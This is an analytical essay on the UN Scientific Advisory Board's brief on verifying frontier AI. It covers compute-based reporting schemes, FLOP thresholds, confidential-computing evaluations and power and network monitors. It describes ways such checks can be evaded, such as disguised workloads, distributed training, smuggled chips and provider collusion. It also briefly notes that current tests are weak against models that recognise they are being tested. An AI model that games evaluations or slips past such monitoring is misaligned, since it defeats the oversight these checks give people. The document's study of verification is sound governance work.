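# The UN Scientific Advisory Board's Brief on Verification of Frontier AI

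## The board, the brief and its case for verification

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* is a six-page brief on how one party could check what another claims about its most advanced artificial intelligence. A company may claim that it tested a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or a government may claim that it is training nothing larger than a treaty allows. Rivals usually have little besides the claim itself to go on. The board, a group of scientists who advise the UN Secretary-General, argues that trusted ways of checking such claims could help keep competition over AI from becoming an arms race. It considers computing power one of the most promising things to check. The board's web page for the brief, *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025), gives the publication date as 13 June 2025.

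### The board

The United Nations (2023) announced the board in a press release on 3 August 2023, in which Secretary-General António Guterres promised that it would advise him and his senior managers. He had committed to such a body in *Our Common Agenda*, his plan for renewing the organisation. An earlier board had the same name. Research Professional News' *UN science board axed* (2017) reported that Guterres was disbanding that 26-member board and would look into a panel that reflected his own priorities.

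Half of the new board came from outside the UN. United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General Creates Scientific Advisory Board* lists seven external scholars among the founding members, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Fei-Fei Li, the Nobel laureate Thomas Südhof and the law professor Thuli Madonsela. The other seats went to the chief scientists of five UN agencies, the Secretary-General's technology envoy and the rector of United Nations University, the UN's research institution. The members' fields included ecology, medicine, law and climate science, so the board was bound to rely on experts outside the board for a subject as specialised as AI verification.

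Fourteen is the best figure for the membership of the board that issued the brief, although official counts differ. A leaflet from the UN Scientific Advisory Board (2025), issued in February of that year, names 14 members, seven external and seven from the UN. The United Nations' *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* for 2025 also gives 14 in its list of outputs, but its summary gives 15, eight of them external. The fifteenth is probably Abdoulaye Djimdé, a Malian malaria researcher. HEJNU's *African Scientific Leadership Gains Global Voice* (2026), from a Ugandan news site, announced his appointment on 11 March 2026, and the summary presumably includes him.

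The board has eleven partner institutions, including the International Science Council and the Global Young Academy. They comment on drafts and suggest experts, and together they represent more than 100,000 working scientists. Under the board's terms of reference (United Nations, 2025), board members serve unpaid and in a personal capacity, and must declare any conflict of interest. The board's small secretariat is in the Secretary-General's Executive Office. The donors in the 2025 accounts are the Italian foundation Fondazione Compagnia di San Paolo, with $1 million, and Quebec's public research fund, with $200,000.

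Two other UN bodies have confusingly similar names. The High-level Advisory Body on AI (2023–24) was a temporary group of 39 people from government, business, civil society and universities. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Launches Advisory Board to Support AI Governance* described its task as recommending how the world should govern AI, in consultation with the Scientific Advisory Board. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the AI panel") consists of 40 experts. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, on the Advisory Body's recommendation, to assess the evidence on AI every year, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Bengio co-chairs the AI panel and is also a member of the board.

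### Who wrote the brief

The members of the UN Scientific Advisory Board set the priorities for their briefs based on the Secretary-General's advice, according to the board's *Publications* page. United Nations University usually writes the first draft, under a partnership that its Centre for Policy Research describes in *Supporting the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board* (2025). The United Nations credits the university with reviewing the evidence and drafting all nine briefs the board finished in 2025, and the university lists *Verification of Frontier AI Models* among its policy briefs. The Executive Office then ran a "risk review" of the texts, which included peer review through the partner institutions, and distributed the ones it approved.

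The board also convened an expert roundtable on this topic and thanks fifteen participants by name. Five of them, Robert Trager, Benjamin Harack, Miles Brundage, Aaron Scher and Mauricio Baker, have written on how to verify international agreements about AI. The other ten were Stuart J. Russell, David Dalrymple, Rajeev Alur, Maral Dadvar, Anderson Rocha, Kapal Dev, Rita Orji, Carina Geldhauser, Neema Mduma and Sébastien Marcel. The two named reviewers of the text were the AI safety researchers Nora Ammann and Dalrymple, and Dalrymple had already taken part in the roundtable.

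The fullest account of the session comes from the Global Young Academy's *GYA Alumni Maral Dadvar contributed to UN Policy Paper*. The academy had nominated Dadvar, who submitted a written piece on how AI could widen inequality. Participants broadly agreed that verification means letting independent parties credibly assess AI developers' claims. They discussed audits, software, hardware and whistleblower protection, all of which reappear in the brief, and debated whether governing AI through computing power was feasible.

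Four of the fifteen had written work that the brief cites. Trager co-wrote a paper on companies that rent out computing power, Brundage led a 2020 paper on how developers could make checkable claims, and both worked with Harack and Scher on a long report about verifying international agreements. The board's account of the purpose of verification comes from a draft of that report. The board also calls a scheme for reporting large training projects promising. According to a footnote, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack and Trager work, was still developing that scheme. The finished report, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), came out on 3 July, three weeks after the brief, so readers could not look up one of the brief's main sources until then.

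This overlap weakens the footnotes as independent support. Where the board cites Harack's draft for a claim, the claim and its support come from the same small group, and the brief contains no separate test of the claim. The board does name the participants and footnote what it borrowed. Few people work on AI verification, and a roundtable without these four would have had less expertise. The brief also includes less hopeful views, reporting that some experts think chip-based verification between states is impossible. The rule on declaring conflicts of interest covers board members, but the terms of reference have no equivalent for invited experts. The UN's own progress report for 2025 lists "assembling inclusive and diverse expert groups for early roundtables" among the year's difficulties.

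The board attached three disclaimers. On the first page, it describes the brief as its own "independent assessment", which need not reflect the views of the UN, its agencies or the wider scientific community. A note at the end attributes the text to "the independent scientists" on the board and extends the disclaimer to the partner institutions. The third, above the discussion of challenges, repeats that the UN has taken no position. The brief is advice to the UN from a body the UN created, and it does not commit any government to anything.

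### What the terms mean

The board defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed "the capabilities of today's most advanced models", a wording it took from a British government paper of October 2023. Under this definition, a model at the frontier in 2023 may no longer qualify two years later. That is acceptable in a briefing paper, but the parties to a treaty would need a fixed threshold.

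Three technical terms recur. *Compute* is the computing power that AI needs and, by extension, the specialised chips that supply it. A *training run* is the long computation that produces a model, in which chips process enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. *Inference* is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. The board gives only one figure for a large run, 10^26 FLOP, in a footnote.

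The board defines *verification* as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party", meaning that one side can confirm what the other has done. The claims may concern a training run, a safety test, a model's measured abilities or how people use it. The board adds the demanding condition that checking must not expose trade secrets or make the system less secure. Harack and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for any process by which states assess each other's compliance with an agreement. Under the board's definition, a company could verify its safety tests to a customer without any treaty. The brief shifts between the two senses, though much of its argument about peace depends on the narrower one.

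### An arms race, and the risks left out

The board says very little about what AI can do. It says that frontier models can perform "many tasks" and are poised to transform healthcare, agriculture, finance, transport and security. The brief contains no test scores, names no model and forecasts no particular ability. Its case for verification does not depend on these details, because if governments believe that AI will determine which countries are powerful, they will compete over it whether or not they are right.

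The board observes that major powers increasingly treat frontier AI as a matter of national security, and warns of a "frontier AI arms race". It says experts and scientists have highlighted the dangers that long-standing international norms and laws could erode, armed forces could build AI into their systems faster, and strategic instability could draw the major powers into more direct confrontation. The brief covers these dangers in a single sentence and does not explain how a race would lead to confrontation. A footnote cites four preprints, which deal with autonomous weapons, the tendency of language models to escalate in military and diplomatic decisions, the folly of racing to superintelligence, and a treaty to cap computing power. Judging by their titles, at least the last two argue for a policy.

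Harack and colleagues do explain it, and describe two routes to war. In the first, an arms race is expensive and makes each side look more threatening to the other, until a government may come to prefer war now to the expense of arming indefinitely. In the second, a state expects a rival to gain a large and lasting advantage, which gives it a reason to attack before that happens. They quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out in 1960 that a country about to acquire an unbeatable surprise weapon might do well to renounce it, if it could find a way, so that its enemy did not strike first in desperation. This would work only if the enemy believed the renunciation, and verification is meant to give it grounds to do so.

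The brief also omits several well-known dangers, including loss of human control over an AI system, accidents, and the use of AI by criminals or terrorists to do great harm. Harack and colleagues, the board's main source, name both misuse and accidents as reasons for states to cooperate. The choice of risks affects the choice of remedy. Two governments worried about each other's strength can learn something useful from how many chips the other has and where they are. Someone worried about loss of control needs to know how a model will behave, and the board concedes that current science gives outsiders no reliable way to verify a model's inner workings. The board came closer to that subject in a separate brief on AI deception in March 2026.

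### Whether verification lowers tension

Following Harack's draft, the UN Scientific Advisory Board says verification can detect violations of an agreement, deter them, and build confidence by letting honest parties show that they comply.

Harack and colleagues explain the value of detection through the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each does better still by cheating alone. Players who meet only once will cheat, but those who meet repeatedly can keep cooperating if they are patient and each can find out what the other did. Without such knowledge, restraint in AI looks foolish. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker of the roundtable and others, points out that a state that makes its own systems safe may weaken its own industry and still face the same hazards from its neighbours' systems. Detection does not reassure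 states by itself, because proof that a rival has cheated is alarming and a false alarm could be worse. To promote peace, the prospect of detection has to deter states from cheating.

How much cheating it prevents depends on the size of the prize, as a simple repeated game makes plain. Suppose that a state gains an amount G in each year it cheats, up to and including the year its partner catches it. The agreement then collapses, and from the next year on the state is worse off by L a year than if both had kept cooperating. Let q be the chance of getting caught in any one year, and d the weight the state puts on next year relative to this one. Cheating does not pay as long as

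q ≥ (1 − d)G / (dL).

With d at 0.9 and a gain twice as large as the loss, a 22 per cent chance of detection each year is enough to deter. If the gain is ten times the loss, the required chance is 111 per cent, so even certain detection would not deter. A lasting military lead, the prize that makes governments race, might be worth that much. Deterrence can then work only if inspectors catch the project before it pays off, or if other states add penalties that make L much larger. The board writes that verification could be tied to enforcement, but does not say who would do the enforcing.

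Confidence-building has the best historical support. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War widened the range of deals that Washington and Moscow could consider, and helped make possible the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State at the time, told legislators that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" but defended the treaty as good enough. However, both governments already wanted a deal, so the precedent doesn't show that better inspection can make governments want one.

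A year after the brief's main source took shape, Harack (2026) similarly argued in *AI Verification* that peace might depend on credible evidence that a state is not turning civilian AI to military use, or not building a superintelligence. He acknowledged that the tools now on sale are probably good enough for commercial models but may not withstand a determined great power. Confidence is therefore hardest to build between the rivals whose confrontation worries the board. Some of them may also resent verification, since the board expects governments to see it as intrusive, or to fear that the location and capacity of their data centres will give away other secrets.

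The board also makes the looser claim that more transparency about AI "capacities and tendencies" could reduce the risk of escalation. Theory supports this claim less. *Racing to the precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build a powerful AI, each of which can go faster by skimping on safety. The team with the best combination of ability and speed wins, and the more it skimped on safety, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. The three were surprised to find that the danger rises as the teams learn more about one another.

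*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), traced much of that result to the assumption that the slightest lead wins the race outright. The three, one of whom later joined the roundtable, let chance affect the outcome and found two opposite effects. Rivals who discover they are neck and neck take more risks, while those who discover they are far apart take fewer, because the leader feels safe and the laggard sees little point in cutting corners. Open information made the race more dangerous only when small leads were highly decisive, and otherwise usually made it safer.

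Both models concern disasters caused by haste, a risk the board does not address, and neither includes an agreement to verify. They do suggest that it matters what the parties reveal and what they have promised. Proof that a rival is keeping to an agreed limit gives a government a reason to slow down, while seeing only the rival's progress may give it a reason to hurry. The board does not distinguish between these two kinds of information. It also does not say which agreement might be violated, although two of its three functions presuppose one. Its argument is strongest as the conditional claim that verification could make limits on AI believable if the major powers want them.

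### Considerations, not recommendations

Under its terms of reference, the board is meant to give rapid advice to Secretary-General Guterres and his managers, but the brief does not advise him to propose, fund or convene anything. The board promises an assessment of technological prospects and "some general considerations", and it leaves political questions about the reporting scheme outside its scope. The word "recommendations" appears in the disclaimer above the section on challenges, and a footnote calls the reporting scheme "this recommendation", but neither is followed by a list of recommendations.

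A few passages still come close to advice. The board says a trusted verification system could be "one of the most important ways to reduce the risks surrounding frontier AI". It states flatly that self-reporting by companies does not replace external oversight. It considers it promising and technically feasible for developers to give notice of large training runs and for the firms that rent out computing power to check that they have done so. Because chip-based tools would take years to develop and install, the board says an incremental approach would have to begin with other techniques, such as self-reporting or tamper-resistant digital records.

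The brief does not say who should take that first step. According to the Global Young Academy, many people at the roundtable wanted a stronger role for the UN, as neutral ground where states could talk, harmonise standards and coordinate verification. The brief comes closest to describing such a role when it mentions "a designated international body" that might receive the notices.

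## What could be verified, and why the brief favours computing power

### What outsiders can check

The UN Scientific Advisory Board believes that outsiders could verify several facts about AI development now or in the near future. They could check how much compute a developer has, how it divides that compute between training and inference, and where the chips are. They could also trace the training data and confirm that the developer carried out the safety tests and precautions it promised. A boxed list adds the use of AI in fields such as healthcare, finance and the armed forces, but the board does not explain how anyone would check that.

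The list does not include what a model is inclined to do. No engineer chose the billions of numbers inside a model, and researchers in *interpretability*, the study of how those numbers produce behaviour, cannot yet explain them reliably enough to convince another party. The board's footnote for this claim offers little support, since it cites a paper on outside scrutiny of AI companies and a book about American economic power. Later work does support the claim. Scher (2026) wrote in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that nobody can yet put a reliable upper limit on a model's capabilities, and that current tests are not very robust to models that can recognise a test.

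The board's phrase "today or in the near future" covers some checks that are much closer to practice than others. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Governing Through the Cloud* that companies that rent out compute could probably estimate how much compute a customer had used and tell large-scale training from inference. But without looking at the customer's confidential code and data, a provider could not check which data went into a model or whether the developer had run a particular safety test. Two years later, Scher still thought that methods for verifying training data needed more research.

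### Four routes to verification

The board names four ways to verify what developers do: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, mechanisms in the hardware, and protection for whistleblowers.

An audit requires access and some trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this can work between a willing company and an outside evaluator. METR, which assesses the risks of advanced models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading developer. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published report, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR on much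 of the assessment, which a rival government probably would not do.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has decades of experience inspecting reluctant countries. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. The agency compares a country's declarations with inspectors' findings, and checks both against outside information such as news reports and scientific papers. Krawec recommends the same cross-checking for AI. The easiest tool to copy would be a public database of news, research and hardware shipments, which requires nobody's consent. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible, because it depends on their goodwill.

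A hardware inventory, the tool closest to the board's interest in compute, gets a low rating. Nuclear facilities must list all their material by type, quantity, form and location, and the agency compares the lists with its inspections to see whether any is missing. Data-centre operators could list their chips in the same way, but no international body has the power to require it. Even an accurate list would be less useful to inspectors than a nuclear inventory, which can reveal that plutonium is missing, an alarming finding in itself. A chip inventory could account for every chip without showing whether they were being used to forecast the weather or train a prohibited model.

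Software audit trails could fill part of that gap. In one common design, every entry in a log contains a mathematical fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry leaves a detectable mismatch. But this cannot show that the developer recorded everything. Scher suggests that AI systems could also review a company's code and report only possible violations, which would keep trade secrets from human inspectors. The inspectors would still have to check that every review took place and that nobody had fooled the AI system.

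The brief gives whistleblowers a single line, but Scher, who took part in the board's roundtable, expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects. He cites as a model a US programme for reporting financial misconduct, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could set up something similar without waiting for new technology.

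### Five reasons for choosing compute

The board focuses mostly on compute because it is necessary, detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated. Large training runs take place in data centres full of chips, which are harder to hide than data or algorithms. A supplier can refuse to sell a chip, whereas anyone who obtains an algorithm can copy it. Some governments already use that power against rivals through export controls, and the board acknowledges that this makes compute contested. Inspectors can also measure compute, for example by operations per second, memory or the connections between chips.

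As evidence that compute is necessary, the board says that the amount used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for the past decade, which is a fourfold increase each year and about a millionfold increase over the decade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) supports this long-term trend. It gives the same doubling time and a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years, which works out at a doubling every five and a half months.

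The trend of compute doubling every six months describes recent models less well. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reproduces estimates by the research institute Epoch AI of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 about 29 months after GPT-4. At the trend rate, compute would have grown nearly thirtyfold in that time, but the estimated increase is only threefold. Other developers' runs may have kept closer to the trend, and OpenAI trained a larger model, GPT-4.5, in between. Even so, a company can evidently release a better flagship model without keeping to the trend.

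The board says that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, but cites no source for the figure. Scher's 2026 paper supports the general picture of concentration, though not the exact share, by naming TSMC, Intel, Samsung and China's SMIC as examples of the handful of companies that make cutting-edge chips.

Ownership of the chips is concentrated too. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) says the AI panel reported in July 2026 that the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 per cent. The board argues that concentration makes verification easier because fewer parties have to agree. But the two most important parties are also the two main rivals, and either could make the system fail by staying out.

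### How the reporting scheme would work

The board's most concrete proposal is an international system for reporting large training runs. A developer that plans to train a highly capable model would first notify its own government or a designated international body. The compute provider would let the developer use the chips only after confirming this notice. Smaller projects would be exempt. The system could later expand into licensing, with providers serving only registered developers from participating countries. The board expects the system to show who is training frontier models and where, and to give developers a commercial reason to comply.

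The paper by Heim and colleagues, which Trager co-wrote, describes almost the same steps. They suggested that a provider could require proof of notification before giving a developer access to compute. They compared the provider's role to that of banks, which must identify their customers and watch for money laundering, and the board repeats the comparison. Few customers need enough chips to train a frontier model, so a provider would have far fewer customers to examine than a bank does.

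A provider would have to establish who the customer is, what kind of work the chips are doing, and how much of it they do. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they already had much of this information. Providers keep names, payment details and hours of use for billing, and often monitor power consumption and network traffic to keep their machines running. Frontier training is recognisable in these records because tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data with one another in regular ways and have little contact with the internet.

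Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues describe one experiment in which classifiers told apart AI workloads of ten different designs with 95 per cent accuracy. However, the researchers in such experiments had mostly run the workloads themselves, under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data centre. An error rate of 5 per cent might also be too high if every false alarm goes to a regulator, and customers with something to hide could disguise their work. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that customers declare what they intend to do, and that an automated system check the declaration and flag doubtful cases for closer review.

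The amount of computation is easier to establish. It is the number of chips, multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed in actual use and the running time:

FLOP = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds.

The board suggests 10^26 FLOP as a possible threshold. A modern AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and 40 per cent utilisation is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, 10,000 chips carry out 4 × 10^18 operations per second and need about 289 days to reach the threshold, while 100,000 chips need about 29 days. Heim and colleagues illustrate the same threshold with 60,000 chips running for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. At the same chip speed, that run would total about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and reach the threshold after about 57 days.

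A provider can do this calculation before the work begins, because the contract states how many chips the customer wants and for how long. The result is an upper limit, since a customer who rents enough chips for one very large training run may use them for twenty small ones, or to answer questions from the public. This is why the declaration and the monitoring matter. Heim and colleagues want providers to track computing speed as well as the total, and to share some information with each other, since a developer might divide a run among several companies.

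### Thresholds in law

Some laws already set thresholds in FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and requires the developer to assess and reduce those risks and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 and told US compute providers to report foreign customers who trained models of that size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

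None of this amounts to verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that authorities in the EU, the US and Britain have relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them or discover undeclared runs. The board's scheme would partly fill this gap, because the compute provider could compare the developer's figure with its own records.

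Deciding where to put the threshold is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would ban training above a specified limit, and those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The lowest comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Scher co-wrote. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit.

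The board's example of 10^26 FLOP lies near the other end. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both fall below it. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24, are also below it. All of these except DeepSeek-V3 are above the EU's threshold. The board wanted to spare small developers, but a threshold of 10^26 FLOP might also have exempted OpenAI from giving notice of GPT-5, its flagship model of 2025.

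### Whether compute still indicates capability

A compute threshold is useful only if models trained with more compute are generally more capable. Historically, they have been. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that increases in compute had improved language models more than better algorithms had. But the link between an individual model's training compute and its abilities has since weakened.

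A fixed computing threshold would permit more capable models every year, partly because training is becoming more efficient. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a result that took 10^26 FLOP with the methods and data of 2019 would take only about 2 × 10^24 with those of 2025. Their runs were ten million times smaller than the board's threshold, so the exact figures may not hold at the frontier.

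Progress at OpenAI has recently become much faster, and it is not clear how much of this is due to efficiency. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, and the loss measures how badly a model then predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

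A compute threshold would detect the change if OpenAI used more chips, but it could miss much of the improvement if OpenAI found better methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who believes that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the wider acceleration in AI research. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation: OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then scaled up its compute. Better methods would still account for some of the improvement under this explanation.

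Pretraining also no longer accounts for all of a model's capability. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of general capability and o3 scored 149, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A threshold would have to count the computing power used in this stage, and the brief does not specify whether its figure of 10^26 FLOP does.

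Models such as o3 also reason at length before they answer, which takes more compute at inference. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when such models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that developers changed several things at about the same time, and that one of its four measures showed no acceleration. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that every existing legal threshold applies to training, and none creates duties for inference. The board's scheme has the same limitation, although it lists the division of compute between training and inference among the things outsiders could verify. Providers could extend the scheme to inference with records they already keep.

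Research is much harder to monitor. Scher cites a study of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them had required the equivalent of fewer than eight top-end chips to develop. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer who wants to push the frontier eventually has to test them at a scale that is easier to detect. Compute is therefore a reasonable guide to who might be building a frontier model, though it predicts the model's capabilities poorly.

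### Who would do the checking

The board mentions that developers can get around compute-based verification by renting data-centre capacity in another country, and that smugglers can hide chips. It raises foreign renting as a problem for tracking hardware, but this is equally a problem for the reporting scheme, because a provider in a country that has not joined has no reason to ask for proof of notification. If smuggled chips are in a secret data centre, there may be no provider to ask for proof. Scher considers unknown data centres the most difficult problem. The board hopes the scheme would reveal "potentially adversarial actors", but those actors have the strongest reason to avoid it.

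Training can also be spread over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulates this and concludes that developers could exceed existing and proposed thresholds without any site being large enough to require registration. Doing so would cost billions of dollars at 10^26 FLOP, but far less at the lower thresholds in some treaty proposals. A low threshold would cover more models but also be easier to evade.

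Heim and colleagues expected that rules in only one country would drive customers elsewhere. They recommended an international arrangement like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering, and suggested that the US and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that took part. They acknowledged that, although most governments want to stop organised crime, some may prefer to attract AI companies with looser rules. They also noted that the threat to withhold chips works only as long as the US and its allies stay ahead in making them.

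Another gap, which the brief does not mention, is that the scheme assumes the developer and the compute provider are separate companies. Google and Meta run their own data centres, and other leading developers have close financial ties to their providers. Heim and colleagues warn that such developers and providers have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They propose closer outside scrutiny, a whistleblower programme and perhaps licences for providers.

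Even an honest provider may not be enough between rival states. American and Chinese companies answer to their own governments, which, as Heim and colleagues note, have legal powers to demand information from them. Beijing would have little reason to accept an American company's assurance about an American developer, and the same would be true for Washington if both were Chinese. The scheme is better suited to a single country or a group of allies. Where no third party has everyone's trust, the board considers verification through the hardware "particularly attractive".

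## Verification built into chips and data centres

To verify that a rival government is complying, inspectors would need to examine its models, its training data and any military or intelligence work on the same chips. These are what both governments most want to hide, so neither will let the other's inspectors look through all of them.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that verification could use *hardware-enabled mechanisms*, which are features in AI chips, or devices attached to them, that report or restrict how the chips are used. Ideally, they would confirm one agreed fact about a training run and reveal nothing else. They could also monitor far more computing than human auditors could, and much of the same engineering would protect models from theft. But for use between rivals, the hardware would have to detect and respond to tampering. Several countries would also have to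 inspect it for back doors and secure the supply chain so that nobody could alter the chips before installation.

The board describes four ways to verify frontier AI without revealing secrets: confidential computing, meters and monitors added to existing chips, new chips with verification built in, and jointly guarded data centres.

### Confidential computing

The most recent AI chips have a feature, *confidential computing*, that already makes some verification possible. It keeps code and data encrypted in memory while the chip works on them, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read them.

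Suppose two states agree not to release any model that scores above 20 per cent on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. State A has a model but will not show anyone its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. State B has written 500 test questions and keeps them secret, because A could otherwise train its model to fail them. Before the test, both states read and agree on a short program that puts the questions to the model, marks the answers and prints the score.

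The chip then produces an *attestation*, a statement of which software it is running, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The statement includes a mathematical fingerprint of the program, which both states compare with the fingerprint of the program they approved. If the two match, A sends its encrypted weights and B sends its encrypted questions. The program runs, and both states learn only that the model scored 14 per cent. If A fears that even a score could carry hidden information, the states can reduce the output to "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues mention this option in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

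A cannot see the test questions, so it has to trust that they measure what B says they measure. Harack and colleagues suggest checking the tests in a similarly private way, but admit that this might never work perfectly. B also needs to know that A will release the same model it submitted. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing a signed record that ties the model's fingerprint to its score, so that users can later check which model is answering them. The prototype worked, but it used ordinary processors and was about a hundred times slower than a graphics chip running the same small model.

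Speed is no longer the main obstacle. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 test of the method on NVIDIA's H100 chip, which the privacy-software group ran with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The test used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of biology data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model. The evaluators tested it on safety prompts that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second set. The encryption adds less than 5 per cent to the computing needed. Legal agreements and code review now take up most of the effort.

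*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the arrangement to an exam whose questions the student has not seen. But Google owned the model and ran the data centre, and its services signed and checked the attestation. Some of the code was proprietary, and the evaluators accepted that they could not inspect all of it. A rival government probably would not. As Trask and colleagues explain, confidential computing protects its users only if the data-centre operator and the chip manufacturer do not collude against them. If both are American, China has little reason to trust that they will not. Security researchers have also found serious flaws in such hardware, and the board doubts that the hardware would keep secrets from every state.

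### Power meters and network monitors

The board's second option is to fit existing chips with power meters and with monitors that measure how much data passes between chips. The devices would sign their readings and reveal any tampering. An inspector would learn how heavily the chips were used and how much data they exchanged, while the operator kept its code and data private. The board notes that such devices cannot verify what the chips are computing.

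Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected that even recognising the type of work from power use would be difficult if a well-resourced state was trying to disguise it. Recent experiments are more encouraging. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models that were new to it. When they disguised training in four different ways, the software detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. It detected the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time, until an extra test raised that to 98 per cent or more. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to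 69 per cent.

Because an inspector may not be able to anticipate every disguise, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only the work an operator had declared and had the software raise an alarm at anything that looked different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among the declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method depends on good reference recordings. If they leave out some permitted work, the alarm sounds almost constantly, which at least shows the inspector that something is wrong. The monitor can miss forbidden training, however, if the operator corrupts the recordings.

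Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model was tiny by current standards. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors might cope by ignoring isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off thousands at once. Even a perfect monitor of this kind would detect training but not show which model the operator was training, or on what data.

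Network equipment can limit traffic as well as measure it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but a very slow one to the outside. Text answers would get through, but the much larger exchanges needed to train one model across many such groups would not. The limit would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code, though inspectors would have to guard the cables.

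Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that fingerprints everything entering or leaving a data centre. The inspector receives only the fingerprints, and the operator stores the data. Later the inspector picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and checks it. If a share *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability

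1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96 per cent chance of finding a false one, however much traffic there is. The board's remark about the limits of retrofitted devices therefore applies to meters but not to fingerprints backed by reruns.

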